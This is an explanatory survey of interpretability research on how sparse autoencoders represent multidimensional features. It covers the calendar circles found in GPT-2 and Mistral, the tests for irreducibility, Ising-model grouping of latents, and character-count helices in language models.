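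The score peaked near k = 4 and fell on both sides, although k = 3 was the only value tested below 4. The peak is slightly puzzling because each input contains four shapes, so k = 4 allows only one active latent per shape. The shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing all four would take ten or eleven active latents. The peak probably marks the setting at which the SAEs came closest to capturing every shape, without fully doing so.

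Two further measurements, the number of latents that respond to a shape and how much of the shape each latent covers, show how the representation changed with k. At low k, the shapes were shattered, and latents were often shared between unrelated shapes. At intermediate k, a compact set of latents spanned each shape. At high k, the representation was diluted, with many redundant latents active on every point. Goodfire describes dilution as conceptually between shattering and capture, because points share some of their latents, but it appeared last as k increased. The team also found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B.

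### Finding the groups without the answer

In a real model, nobody can choose latents by comparing them with the true shape. Bhalla and colleagues therefore tested whether their Ising model could find the groups from the latents' activity alone. Once they have recorded which latents are active on each input, the method has four steps:

1. Fit the fields h_i and couplings J_ij. Computing the exact probabilities would require a sum over 2^512 patterns of activity, so the fitting procedure instead adjusts the numbers until each latent's state is as predictable as possible from all the others.
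2. Penalise complexity during fitting, so that chance associations do not produce weak couplings.
3. Group the latents with a standard algorithm that looks for densely connected communities in the network of couplings.
4. Run PCA on each group's latent values and check that the variance drops sharply after the first few components, as it should for a low-dimensional shape.

With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula. If p₊₊ is the share of inputs on which both are active, p₋₋ the share on which neither is, and p₊₋ and p₋₊ the shares on which just one is, then

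J = ¼ ln(p₊₊ p₋₋ / (p₊₋ p₋₊))

Suppose each of two latents is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, they are active together on 0.01% of inputs and J is 0. If they are active together on 0.5%, J is 1.32. If they are active together less often than chance, on only 0.001%, J is −0.58. The fields cancel in this formula, so a latent that is active on most inputs doesn't get a high coupling for that reason alone.

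With more latents, accounting for the others can remove the coupling between two of them. For example, a weekday latent and a month latent may often be active together because schedules contain both weekdays and months. If a third latent detects schedules and fully explains the association, the coupling between the first two is zero. This requires the SAE to have a latent for the common cause.

The signs of the couplings help to show how an SAE represents a shape, because they are positive under capture, negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. Bhalla and colleagues average these signs, counted as +1 or −1, over all pairs in the group. An average near +1 in a small group indicates capture, one near −1 in a large group indicates shattering, and anything in between in a large group indicates dilution.

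The boundary between shattering and dilution depends on a threshold that the researcher chooses. For example, suppose ten latents are arranged around a circle, with two neighbours active at each point. Of the 45 pairs, the 10 neighbouring ones have positive couplings and the other 35 have negative ones, so the average is −0.56. This counts as shattering with a threshold of 0.5 and as dilution with a threshold of 0.6.

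Negative couplings are also hard to detect when latents are rare. Two independent latents that are each active on one input in 100,000 would be active together on one in ten billion. Never seeing them together is therefore expected by chance and provides almost no evidence that they exclude each other. The synthetic shapes were much more common, each present on a twelfth of the inputs.

The strong couplings formed blocks that matched the true shapes, and subset reconstructions from the recovered groups had the right form for all eight kinds of shape, even for SAEs that had not achieved capture. The blocks were clearest when k was between about 8 and 16. At lower k, latents shared between shapes blurred the blocks, and at higher k, individual shapes split into several blocks. The best k for finding groups was higher than the k at which the capture score peaked, and closer to the ten or eleven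 active latents that four shapes need.

Another approach builds the groups into the autoencoder. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes "block-sparse featurizers", which divide the latents into fixed blocks before training and limit the number of active blocks. An active block counts once toward this limit however many of its latents are used, so the limit no longer favours splitting a shape into pieces. Latent values can also be negative, so a block can represent every point in the subspace it spans.

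On a similar mixture of known shapes, Fel and colleagues matched each shape with the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. Their three designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the best possible score of 0.99, while an ordinary TopK SAE scored about 0.53. This supports the idea that penalising latents individually breaks up the shapes. But the score requires a single block to reconstruct a whole shape, so it may be a poor measure of what a good grouping of an ordinary SAE's latents could recover. The data was also a sum of low-dimensional manifolds, which is the structure the new designs assume.

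### How far the data resembles real activations

Neither team claims that real activations are sums of clean manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues adopted this model because it let them define capture precisely and check the answer, and Fel and colleagues call it a hypothesis. A method's success on synthetic data therefore shows only that it can find manifolds when they exist. A real feature may have no separate manifold to recover if it has fuzzy edges or changes shape depending on which other features are present.

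All the shapes in the 48-shape benchmark are also equally common and occur independently, whereas features in text differ greatly in frequency and often appear together. Independence particularly helps the Ising model, because any association between latents must then come from the shapes or the SAE. The shapes also have no separate intensity, so every point on a circle is equally far from its centre. This is the condition under which Michaud and colleagues saw tiling, and they thought it less realistic.

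The space isn't very crowded either. Together the shapes need 126 dimensions, and the space has 128. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as beginning only when the shapes need more dimensions than the space has, so these shapes aren't in superposition. Their randomly oriented subspaces do overlap somewhat, but a language model could be much more crowded, since it may have to represent many times more features than it has dimensions.

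Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that the synthetic SAE experiments in common use are too small, unstandardised and unrealistic to be meaningful. Their benchmark is larger and includes features that are correlated, arranged in hierarchies and in superposition. It reproduces several problems that researchers had already seen in language-model SAEs, such as latents that reconstruct well but do not match the underlying features.

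They also found that SAEs using matching pursuit to choose their latents improved their reconstructions by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features. Matching pursuit is closely related to the ideal encoder in the capture theorem. When many features overlap, a better encoder can therefore reduce reconstruction error without making the latents more accurate.

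## Calendar circles found by inspecting GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues produced the best-known pictures of multidimensional features by searching two language models without specifying which concepts to look for. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2 small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They judged the plots by eye and with two statistical tests.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Adam Yedidia had already found that the vectors GPT-2 learns for token positions form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. Those vectors only record where a token is in the text, whereas the calendar circles represent concepts.

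### Three circles in GPT-2

For GPT-2, the team used a layer 7 SAE that Joseph Bloom had released with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). Spectral clustering produced 1,000 groups, and the team looked through plots of about 500. A team member explained in a comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) that they chose the 500 groups whose decoder directions had the highest average cosine similarity.

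This choice favours circles whose points share a long vector. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle centred on zero have an average similarity of −0.17, so such a group would rank near the bottom. If the days also share a vector twice as long as the circle's radius, as in the earlier example, the average is 0.77. The uninspected half could therefore contain circles without a long shared vector.

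In the published plots, weekdays and months each form a ring in calendar order in the second and third principal components. The years of the twentieth century do the same in the third and fourth.

Mendel argues that the order of the days is the interesting part. The clustering algorithm had no information about the calendar, and the researchers used the day names only to colour the points. The algorithm does look for similar directions, so it is not surprising that weekday latents point in similar directions or share a small subspace.

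Another commenter on Mendel's post ran PCA on the decoder directions of the weekday latents alone. The days came out in the right order, but the order was much harder to see than in the reconstructions. The commenter also noticed that these latents tended to be active on several days, with different strengths. Part of the order is therefore in the activation values, which a map of decoder directions leaves out.

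*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also proposed grouping latents by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. According to the team member's comment, this method produced no interesting groups in their experiments. This may be because latents that tile a circle are seldom active together, but the team did not test this explanation.

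### Two circles in Mistral 7B

For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues trained their own SAEs on layers 8, 16 and 24, using over a billion tokens, but they report groups only for layer 8. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 groups from their graph method and again found weekdays and months in order. They saw no other group that looked both interesting and clearly irreducible.

In the Mistral circles, tokens for "weekend" lie between Saturday and Sunday, and seasons lie among the months, with "winter" between December and January. These positions make sense, and nobody had chosen the words in advance. However, a token that moderately activates the latents for both Saturday and Sunday would land between them automatically, so the plot does not show whether the model treats the circle as continuous. The team examined continuity separately, using phrases for times early and late in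 the day.

To see how much the weekday group depended on their settings, they tried 21 similarity thresholds between 0.1 and 1 and linked each latent to its two, three or four nearest neighbours. For each combination, they found the group that best matched the original weekday group, again using Jaccard similarity. If the original had ten latents and a new group contained eight of them plus two others, the score would be 8/12, or 0.67. The number of neighbours made little difference. Whether the weekday group still appeared depended mainly on keeping the threshold within the middle range described earlier.

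This tests stability, and the original settings get a perfect score by definition. It shows that the researchers did not need one exact threshold to find the weekdays, but not that the group contains all the right latents or that the same threshold would suit other features.

Engels and colleagues also argue that the groups should span almost separate subspaces, because a threshold T limits the similarity between directions in different groups. At T = 0.5 this guarantee is weak, because directions only 60 degrees apart satisfy it and combinations of several directions can be closer still. The general bound they prove for groups of d directions, Td/(1 − Td), gives no usable limit at this threshold when d is 2 or more. A plot of one group may therefore contain part of a feature that belongs to another.

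### Two tests for irreducibility

A plot can look two-dimensional even if it combines two simpler features. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as a possible example. A model may need both to represent place names, but they count as separate features if they vary independently. Dog breeds are a different case, because a model could give each breed its own direction and activate only one at a time. The plot would have several dimensions, but the breeds would not form a single irreducible feature.

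The separability index tests for independence. Let f be a point in the plot, and let a and b be its coordinates after a rotation R. The index is

S(f) = min over R of I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information,

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are independent. A high value of S means the coordinates remain dependent no matter how the axes are rotated, which is evidence against splitting the feature.

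Taking the minimum matters because a shape's coordinates can be dependent at one rotation and independent at another. Suppose four equally common points lie at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Knowing the horizontal coordinate does not help to predict the vertical one, so the mutual information is zero. After a turn of 45 degrees, the points lie at (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). A horizontal coordinate of 1.41 now implies a vertical coordinate of 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The index takes the lower value and treats the square as separable. Four equally common seasons at the corners of a square would therefore fail the test, even though they form a cycle.

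To calculate the index, the team centred and rescaled each set of points, then tried 1,000 rotation angles. At each angle they counted how many points fell in each cell of a 40 by 40 grid and computed the mutual information from these counts. They kept the smallest result across all the angles.

Small samples can inflate this estimate. If no two of 16 points share a row or column of the grid, the formula gives 4 bits, even if their coordinates were drawn independently. Trying many angles and keeping the minimum reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so a group active on few tokens may still score too high.

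The ε-mixture index (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) tests for parts that do not occur together. It finds the narrow band that contains the largest possible share of the points:

M_ε(f) = max over v, c of P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²])

Here v sets the direction of the band, c sets its position, and E is the average over all points. The square root measures how far the points typically lie from the band's centre line. With ε = 0.1, the value the team used, a point counts as inside the band if its distance from that line is less than a tenth of the typical distance. If many points fit in such a band, one coordinate barely changes for much of the data, which suggests those points belong to a simpler feature. A low score is therefore evidence that the feature is irreducible.

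For example, seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon have a mixture index of 0.29, because the best band contains two of the seven. Engels and colleagues searched for the best band by gradient descent, which adjusts v and c in many small steps. This requires a smooth quantity, so they made the band's sharp edge gradual and sharpened it as the search went on.

They tried both tests on synthetic shapes and on the plane that showed the GPT-2 weekdays:

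| Points | ε-mixture index | Separability index, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic mixture | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Synthetic separable shape | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Synthetic circle | 0.18 | 2.68 |
| GPT-2 weekdays, components 2 and 3 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

The separable shape shows why both tests are necessary, since its low mixture index alone would look like strong evidence of irreducibility. The weekdays score much worse than the synthetic circle on both tests, and nearly half of their points fit into one narrow band. This is probably because many points come from tokens that activate the group only weakly. Those points would gather near the tip of the cone, where a single band would contain many of them.

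Two unrelated latents can get nearly the same scores as the weekdays. Suppose they have perpendicular decoder directions, are never active on the same token, and have values spread evenly between zero and some maximum. After the procedure drops the inputs that activate neither, every point lies on one of two lines. The mixture index is about 0.54, and the separability index is slightly below 1 bit. So the weekday scores alone do not establish that there is a circle. Engels and colleagues claim only that the weekday plane scores better than planes from typical groups.

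### How the calendar groups ranked

To compare all 1,000 GPT-2 groups, the team calculated both indices for the planes formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, using fewer planes for groups with too few latents. They averaged each index over the planes and ranked the groups by

(1 − average M) × average S

The weekday group came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. The team call the product one of many possible ways to combine the scores. They also tried sorting the groups by each index separately and giving every group the better of its two positions. This put the weekdays 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

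The month group ranked lower under the second rule because that rule rewards a group for doing very well on one test, however badly it does on the other. At most 104 groups can rank in the top 52 on at least one test, so the month group must have been outside the top 52 on both. The product ranked it highly because it did fairly well on each. The definition of irreducibility requires a feature to pass both tests, so the product seems more suitable, although it also lets a very high separability score make up for a poor mixture score.

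These ranks are much better than chance. Three groups picked at random would all be in the top 28 only about once in 50,000 attempts, and in the top 105 about once in 900. The scores therefore tend to be better for the groups that people had picked by eye. But both the scores and the people's choices were based on the same reconstructions, so their agreement is not independent evidence about the model's activations.

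A researcher working down the ranking would have reached all three calendar groups after viewing 28 plots instead of about 500. But eight groups ranked above the weekdays without showing an equally recognisable shape, so a group with a high score is worth inspecting but may not contain a multidimensional feature.

Averaging over planes can also hide a good candidate. If one plane scores 2 bits for separability and the other three score 0.1, the average is under 0.6, and a group that scores 0.6 on every plane would rank above it. A feature that needs components 1 and 3 would not appear undistorted in any of the tested planes. The full definition covers every way of splitting a feature of any dimension, but these tests use only two-dimensional views.

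### Why there were so few

Inspecting about 2,500 groups turned up only five calendar circles. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable features. They suggest that they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring groups, that most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, that their clustering may miss some features, or that there may not be many. The team member who commented on Mendel's post added that the models or SAEs may have been too small.

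Some of the top-ranked groups support the first suggestion. Their plots all showed clear patterns when the researchers coloured the points by the current token. In a group for "such" and another for "B", the points were also partly grouped by the next token. These groups may contain meaningful structure that does not look like a familiar shape.

There was also some debate about whether the researchers had found circles because they expected them. Earlier work had shown that small networks could use circles to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes the discovery as a streetlight effect, after the person who searches for lost keys only where there is light. Mendel concluded that other structures probably remained unnoticed. One commenter replied that circles are the natural way to represent this kind of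 addition, so they should be common whether or not researchers look for them.

Another commenter pointed out that people looking at flat slices will mostly recognise flat shapes. Some slices of a four-dimensional cube could be mistaken for a circle. These objections don't cast doubt on the calendar order, but they do mean that the number of multidimensional features found this way is a poor estimate of how many a model has.

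According to *Feature manifolds*, Modell and colleagues (2025) later recovered the weekday feature and found others, such as the names of colours. This suggests that the original search missed some features, but it does not show how common they are.

### What inspection can establish

The search found calendar circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, using separately trained SAEs and different clustering algorithms, so the circles are unlikely to be a quirk of one SAE. They support the limited claim that some groups of latents reconstruct a concept as a recognisable shape whose points follow calendar order.

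Engels's later thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, describes the work as "the first definitive evidence of causal, multi-dimensional features" and says that it refuted the one-dimensional hypothesis. The paper itself calls its evidence for the multidimensional superposition hypothesis preliminary. These statements are compatible if they refer to different claims. One irreducible circle is enough to refute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but a general theory of activations has to account for far more than a few calendar circles. The claim that the features are causal depends on the team's interventions, because a plot cannot show that a model uses a shape.

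The SAE's errors affect both the plots and the statistical tests. The GPT-2 SAE explained 93% of the variance in layer 7, with about 57 latents active on an average token. When Bloom replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from about 3.3 to 3.45, so the probability it gave to the correct token fell by roughly 14% on average.

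These figures describe the whole layer, and the errors in a rare feature may be larger. If one token in 1,000 is a weekday, and weekday activations vary about as much as others, the SAE could lose all the weekday variation and its overall score would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. An encoder that tends to miss weakly active latents can also raise the mixture index, because more points then fall on straight lines, even if the model's own activations fill the plane.

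In Mistral 7B, the days also formed a circle when raw activations from 49 weekday arithmetic prompts were projected onto the weekday plane described earlier. The SAE helped to choose this plane but did not determine where the activations fell within it, so the encoder is unlikely to have created the weekday circle. This result does not extend to every group that scored well on the reconstructions.

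## Comparing the pictures with a variable known in advance

Researchers can draw a concept's shape without an autoencoder if they know the concept's value on every input. They average the model's activations over all inputs that share a value, plot the averages, and compare the result with the picture from a group of latents. If the two agree, the autoencoder is unlikely to have created the shape.

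### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line contains and how wide the document's lines are, then work out whether the next word will fit. It receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

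Their main variable is the line character count, the number of characters since the last line break, including the current token's. To get text with known counts, they removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

The latents came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. The team computed the average value of each of its 10 million latents at every count and found ten whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count. One of the first they noticed was active at counts of about 35 to 55, and another at about 45 to 65.

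For most counts, two of the ten latents are active, and their relative strength gives an approximate position. Of the two latents above, the first should be more active at a count of 47 and the second at a count of 53. Latents for later positions cover wider ranges, so they locate a token less precisely towards the end of a long line.

The team then plotted the same variable without using the latents. They averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three they twist in a more complicated way. The curve is one-dimensional but bends through about six dimensions.

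To compare the two, they reconstructed every activation from the ten latents alone, averaged these reconstructions by count, and plotted them in the same six dimensions. The reconstructed curve followed the original closely, with mild kinks near the decoder directions. One would expect such kinks from tiling, because the reconstruction stays in the plane spanned by two latents' decoder directions while those two are active, then bends into a different plane when another latent replaces one of them.

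This comparison is better evidence than a plot of the latents alone, because the averaged curve does not depend on the crosscoder. But the team chose the ten latents because they varied smoothly with the count, which makes a tidy picture more likely. Plotting both curves in the six dimensions of the averages also hides any part of the reconstruction outside those dimensions.

The team also did not know at the start which variable to use. They had first tried to study the task without latents and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They found the right variable by using the latents, and could then check it against the labelled text.

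### Why a count needs more than a line

A linear probe, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of an activation's entries, recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985. A probe can succeed equally well whether the model stores the count along a straight line or a helix, because height along the helix's axis rises steadily with the count and the weighted sum can exclude the rotation.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, fitting 150 distinguishable positions on a straight line would require some vectors to be far longer than others, which would cause problems for the model's later computations. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length. Second, a curve allows a linear operation to rotate the positions, which is impossible in one dimension.

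The model appears to use this kind of rotation to detect the end of a line. It represents the line width on a second curve at the line-break tokens. In the activations, the vectors for a count and the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, transform the two curves so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A close match between the current count and the line width indicates that the line is nearly full.

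Several such heads, each with a different offset, together produce a third curve, which represents the number of characters remaining. This curve needs fewer dimensions, with 92% of its variance in the first two components, probably because it covers a much smaller range of values.

### Ringing

The vectors for neighbouring character counts point in similar directions. As the counts move apart, the similarity falls below zero, then becomes positive again at still larger distances. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, after the ripples that appear in a signal next to a sharp peak. They found it in the averaged activations, in the probes they trained to recognise each count, and in the decoder directions.

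They explain it as a result of fitting many positions into few dimensions. Suppose the positions lie on a circle, and each position's vector should be similar to those of its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with as many dimensions as positions. The similarity then has a narrow peak at zero distance. This peak is the sum of a constant and waves that complete one cycle around the circle, two cycles, three cycles and so on. The constant needs one dimension and each wave needs two.

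In five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the constant and the first two waves. If the peak is very narrow, their weights are almost equal, and the similarity between two positions separated by an angle θ is roughly

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 when θ is zero, falls to 0 at 72 degrees and to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The ripples appear because the faster waves that would cancel them are missing.

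The team also produced ringing in a simulation of 100 points moving on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. In three dimensions, the points settle into a curve like the seam of a baseball. The curves that Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years have the same form.

A sharper representation should also have larger ripples, and the ripples did grow as the peaks narrowed over the first few layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The wave description is approximate because it ignores how the latents' ranges widen, but it explains at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

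These arguments show that ringing is a good way to keep many positions distinct in a small space, but they do not establish that this need produced the ringing during training. A helix in a plot need not mean that the variable repeats. The character count has no natural period, yet its curve loops because it has to fit into a few dimensions.

### What an average hides

Averaging makes a representation look more precise than it is on any single token. The probes for individual counts had a typical error of about five characters. If the errors on different tokens are independent, averaging 400 tokens reduces the error to about a quarter of a character. The curve is then very thin, although the individual tokens form a much wider cloud around it.

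In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, without an SAE. They found a similar helix at layer 5, and three components contained 96.8% of the variance of the averages. When they examined individual tokens in three coordinates fitted to display a helix, an ideal helix accounted for only 69% of the variance. The two percentages measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, but a plot of the averages alone would have shown little of the scatter among individual tokens.

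Averaging by one variable can also mix in the effect of another. In the rewrapped text, a count of 140 can only occur in a document with wide lines, so the averages at high counts might partly reflect line width. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represented line width only at the line breaks, which makes this less of a concern. However, some count latents depended on line width. Of three that were active at roughly 20 to 45 characters, one was active at all widths, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line.

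Apart from such cases, crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve in nearly the same way. This is evidence against Michaud and colleagues' worry that a larger dictionary would keep cutting a manifold into finer pieces. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line gives the latents a fixed point to begin from. Weekdays form a circle, which has no starting point, so the result may not apply to them.

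### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues compared latents with known values for a wider range of concepts. They used activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each input. For temperature, age, colour, day, year and geographical location, they wrote the value into a template, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". For formality, sentence length and political bias, they used existing or adapted texts.

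In a PCA of the raw activations, days formed a circle, years a helix, temperatures and ages a line, and locations a branching tree. The team then trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of general text to see how the SAEs would divide these shapes.

Bhalla and colleagues used five SAE designs, which differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents low. The standard design uses a sparsity penalty, while TopK limits the number of active latents per token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its value passes a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested sets of latents, with the smaller sets trained to reconstruct the activation by themselves. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the number of entries in the activation. All except those of the standard design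 had 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. Of the 25 SAEs they list for these designs, 16 met that threshold.

For each concept, latents were selected one at a time by how much variance their decoder directions explained, and the activations were reconstructed after each step from the latents selected so far. With one latent, the reconstructed points lie along a ray. Adding the next latent extends the reconstruction to another region or bends part of it in a new direction. As more latents are added, the reconstruction approximates the smooth shape more closely with straight or flat pieces.

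If an SAE had captured the circle of days, two latents would have been enough to explain its variance. Instead, the variance explained kept rising until the number of latents was well above the shape's dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these SAEs dilute the shapes.

This conclusion is plausible, but other factors could produce a similar curve of variance explained. The prompts about days also varied the time of day, so some of the extra latents may have reconstructed the time. Some of the selected latents may also rarely be active, in which case a smaller group might have done better. The published curve is an average over concepts and SAEs, which could hide a few shapes that an SAE did capture.

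The latents' responses to individual values give more direct evidence. In most of the SAEs, some latents for years responded to the final digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 is active at about 20 separate places on the helix across the 199 years in the test, rather than along one stretch, and a second latent has to indicate the decade.

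Tokenisation may contribute to this. Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1987 becomes "198" followed by "7", and the activation at the last token is the one for the final digit. Some of these latents might therefore respond to a 7 at the end of any number, and the template prompts alone would not show whether they do.

The team mapped which latent responded most strongly in each part of the space around the circle formed by the days. They sampled points throughout the space of the first three principal components, including where there were no real activations, and ran each point through the SAE. Different latents responded most strongly around different days, but the boundaries between their regions depended on the SAE's design. TopK SAEs tended to divide the space by angle, while standard SAEs tended to divide it along straight lines.

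Bhalla and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs using optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total difference between them is smallest. Decoder directions matched poorly between SAE designs, and the latents' values on random text matched only slightly better. On inputs from a single concept, the values matched strongly, which suggests that a shape is more reproducible than the latents that make it up. But this last comparison was also the easiest of the three, because the inputs differed mainly in the concept's value, and any SAE that represented the concept would have to track that value.

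### Which view matched best

Bhalla and colleagues plotted only the first three latents selected for each concept and treated the raw activations as the correct answer. They found that decoder-subspace projection matched the raw activations for days and colours better than subset reconstruction or the latents' values did.

Using only three latents favours the projection over the reconstruction. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each weekday, with the seven decoder directions spaced evenly in a plane. A reconstruction from three latents shows three days and puts the other four at zero. But any two directions span the plane, so the projection shows the full circle. A reconstruction from all seven latents would show the full circle too.

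The comparison therefore supports using the projection mainly when an SAE spreads a shape over many latents and a researcher has found only a few of them, since the projection is then likely to give a more complete picture. Using raw activations as the standard also favours the projection, which comes directly from them. A projection can show a ring whatever latents are chosen, so a close match does not confirm that the group of latents is correct.

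### Which measure grouped the latents

A second test compared how well different measures of association group latents for the same concept. It used three latents for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. A good measure should give high scores to pairs of latents from the same concept and low scores to pairs from different concepts.

| Measure | What it compares | Separation of the three concepts |
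|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | The latents' directions | Failed |
| Pearson correlation | Their activation values across inputs | Failed |
| Pointwise mutual information | How often both are active, relative to chance | Less clear than the two below |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one is active when the other is | Among the clearest |
| Ising coupling | Their direct association, given all the other latents | Among the clearest |

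Bhalla and colleagues argue that latents should be grouped by when they are active rather than by where they point. However, nine latents are a small basis for a general ranking. They form 36 pairs, and only nine of those pairs are from the same concept. Colours, days and temperature are also largely unrelated, so they are easier to separate than weekdays and months, which often appear in the same text.

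The team's selection method probably also put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Each step selects a direction that explains what the earlier ones did not, so the selected directions tend to differ. If ten latents are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring ones have a similarity of 0.81, and linking neighbours would easily connect all ten. But once the procedure has picked one, its next choice is 72 or 108 degrees away, with a similarity of 0.31 or −0.31. A test on the selected latents could therefore fail even though grouping the full set by direction would work. Engels and colleagues did find the weekdays in two other models by comparing directions.

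Conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model. The Ising model has an advantage when latents exclude each other, but the selected latents probably overlapped enough for both measures to work, as they should under dilution. The test therefore provides little evidence about shapes that an SAE has shattered.

Finding a group in a whole SAE is much harder than sorting nine latents that already belong to known concepts. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs of latents. Even if only one unrelated pair in 100,000 had a misleadingly high score, the search would produce more than 5,000 false links.

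### A shape without a known variable

Bhalla and colleagues also tried the Ising model on a full BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without using any labels, and they could compare these groups with the shapes from their labelled inputs. This is better evidence for the method than the test on nine latents, because the groups had to be found among all the SAE's latents.

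In the same search, the team also found a shape that nobody had been looking for. They interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, meaning the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. In a post about the work, Goodfire shows more shapes from the search and says the team were surprised by how rich and specific they were.

The method checks every group for a sharp drop in variance, but a group that passes could still represent something other than what its name suggests. Bhalla and colleagues plot and interpret the uncertainty group but don't compare it with an independent measure of uncertainty. The texts might also differ in scientific field or in how many numbers they contain, and either difference could produce an ordered shape.

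They present the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and call recovering shapes from ordinary SAEs "possible but unreliable", because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. Goodfire also doubts that processing an SAE's latents afterwards is the most efficient approach, and is developing other designs.

The uncertainty hypothesis would not be hard to test. People who had not seen the plot could rate how much uncertainty new passages express. The passages would be chosen so that topic and the use of numbers vary independently of the rating. If position along the shape still followed the ratings, the label "uncertainty" would have the kind of support that the temperature group already gets from its prompts.

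## Shapes that come from the autoencoder

A group of latents can belong to the right concept and still produce the wrong shape. The points in a subset reconstruction are outputs of the SAE, so their arrangement depends on the SAE's encoder as well as on the model's activations.

### A circle drawn as a star

Suppose a model's activations fill a circle of radius one evenly, and an SAE has three latents with decoder directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each latent's value is

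z_i = max(0, cos(θ − φ_i) − 0.3)

where θ is the angle of the input and φ_i is the angle of the decoder direction. This is an ordinary ReLU latent with a threshold of 0.3.

The cosine exceeds 0.3 within 72.5 degrees of a latent's direction, so each latent is active on an arc of 145 degrees. Neighbouring arcs overlap by 25 degrees. On the rest of the circle, about 79% of it, only one latent is active, so the reconstructed point lies on that latent's ray. An input at 0 degrees is reconstructed at a radius of 0.7. At 60 degrees, two latents each have a value of 0.2, and because their directions are 120 degrees apart, the reconstructed point is also at a radius of 0.2.

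The plot is a three-armed star. Inputs from the overlaps form a small triangle around the centre, and an arm runs outward from each corner. About half the points on each arm lie in its outermost quarter, so the plot seems to contain three clusters. Inputs at 30 and −30 degrees land on the same point. A reader could easily conclude that the concept has three categories, even though the activations form a continuous ring.

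More latents with the same threshold give a rounder picture:

| Latents | Part of the circle with only one active | Smallest radius divided by largest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 39% | 0.82 |
| 6 | None | 0.92 |
| 12 | None | 0.99 |

With twelve latents, the radius varies by about 1%, and every point is within about one degree of its true angle.

The shape also depends on the threshold. If each latent adds 1 to the cosine instead of subtracting 0.3, every latent is active around the whole circle, and even three latents produce an exact circle. The star therefore comes from latents being at zero, which a sparsity penalty encourages.

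The encoder produces the star because it sets each latent's value without adjusting for the others. The decoder directions do not cause it, since non-negative combinations of them can reach every point in the plane, and projecting the same inputs onto the decoder subspace would show the circle.

Training on this circle alone would find better values. But in a real SAE, the thresholds also have to keep latents inactive on unrelated text, which might leave a rare feature looking something like the star. This would be hard to detect from the SAE's overall score. The star misses 36% of the circle's variance, but if the circle accounts for 1% of the layer's variance, the score falls by only 0.36 percentage points.

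### Missing halves and missing points

Bhalla and colleagues point out that every subset reconstruction lies in a cone because latent values cannot be negative. The cone is a ray for one latent and a wedge for two.

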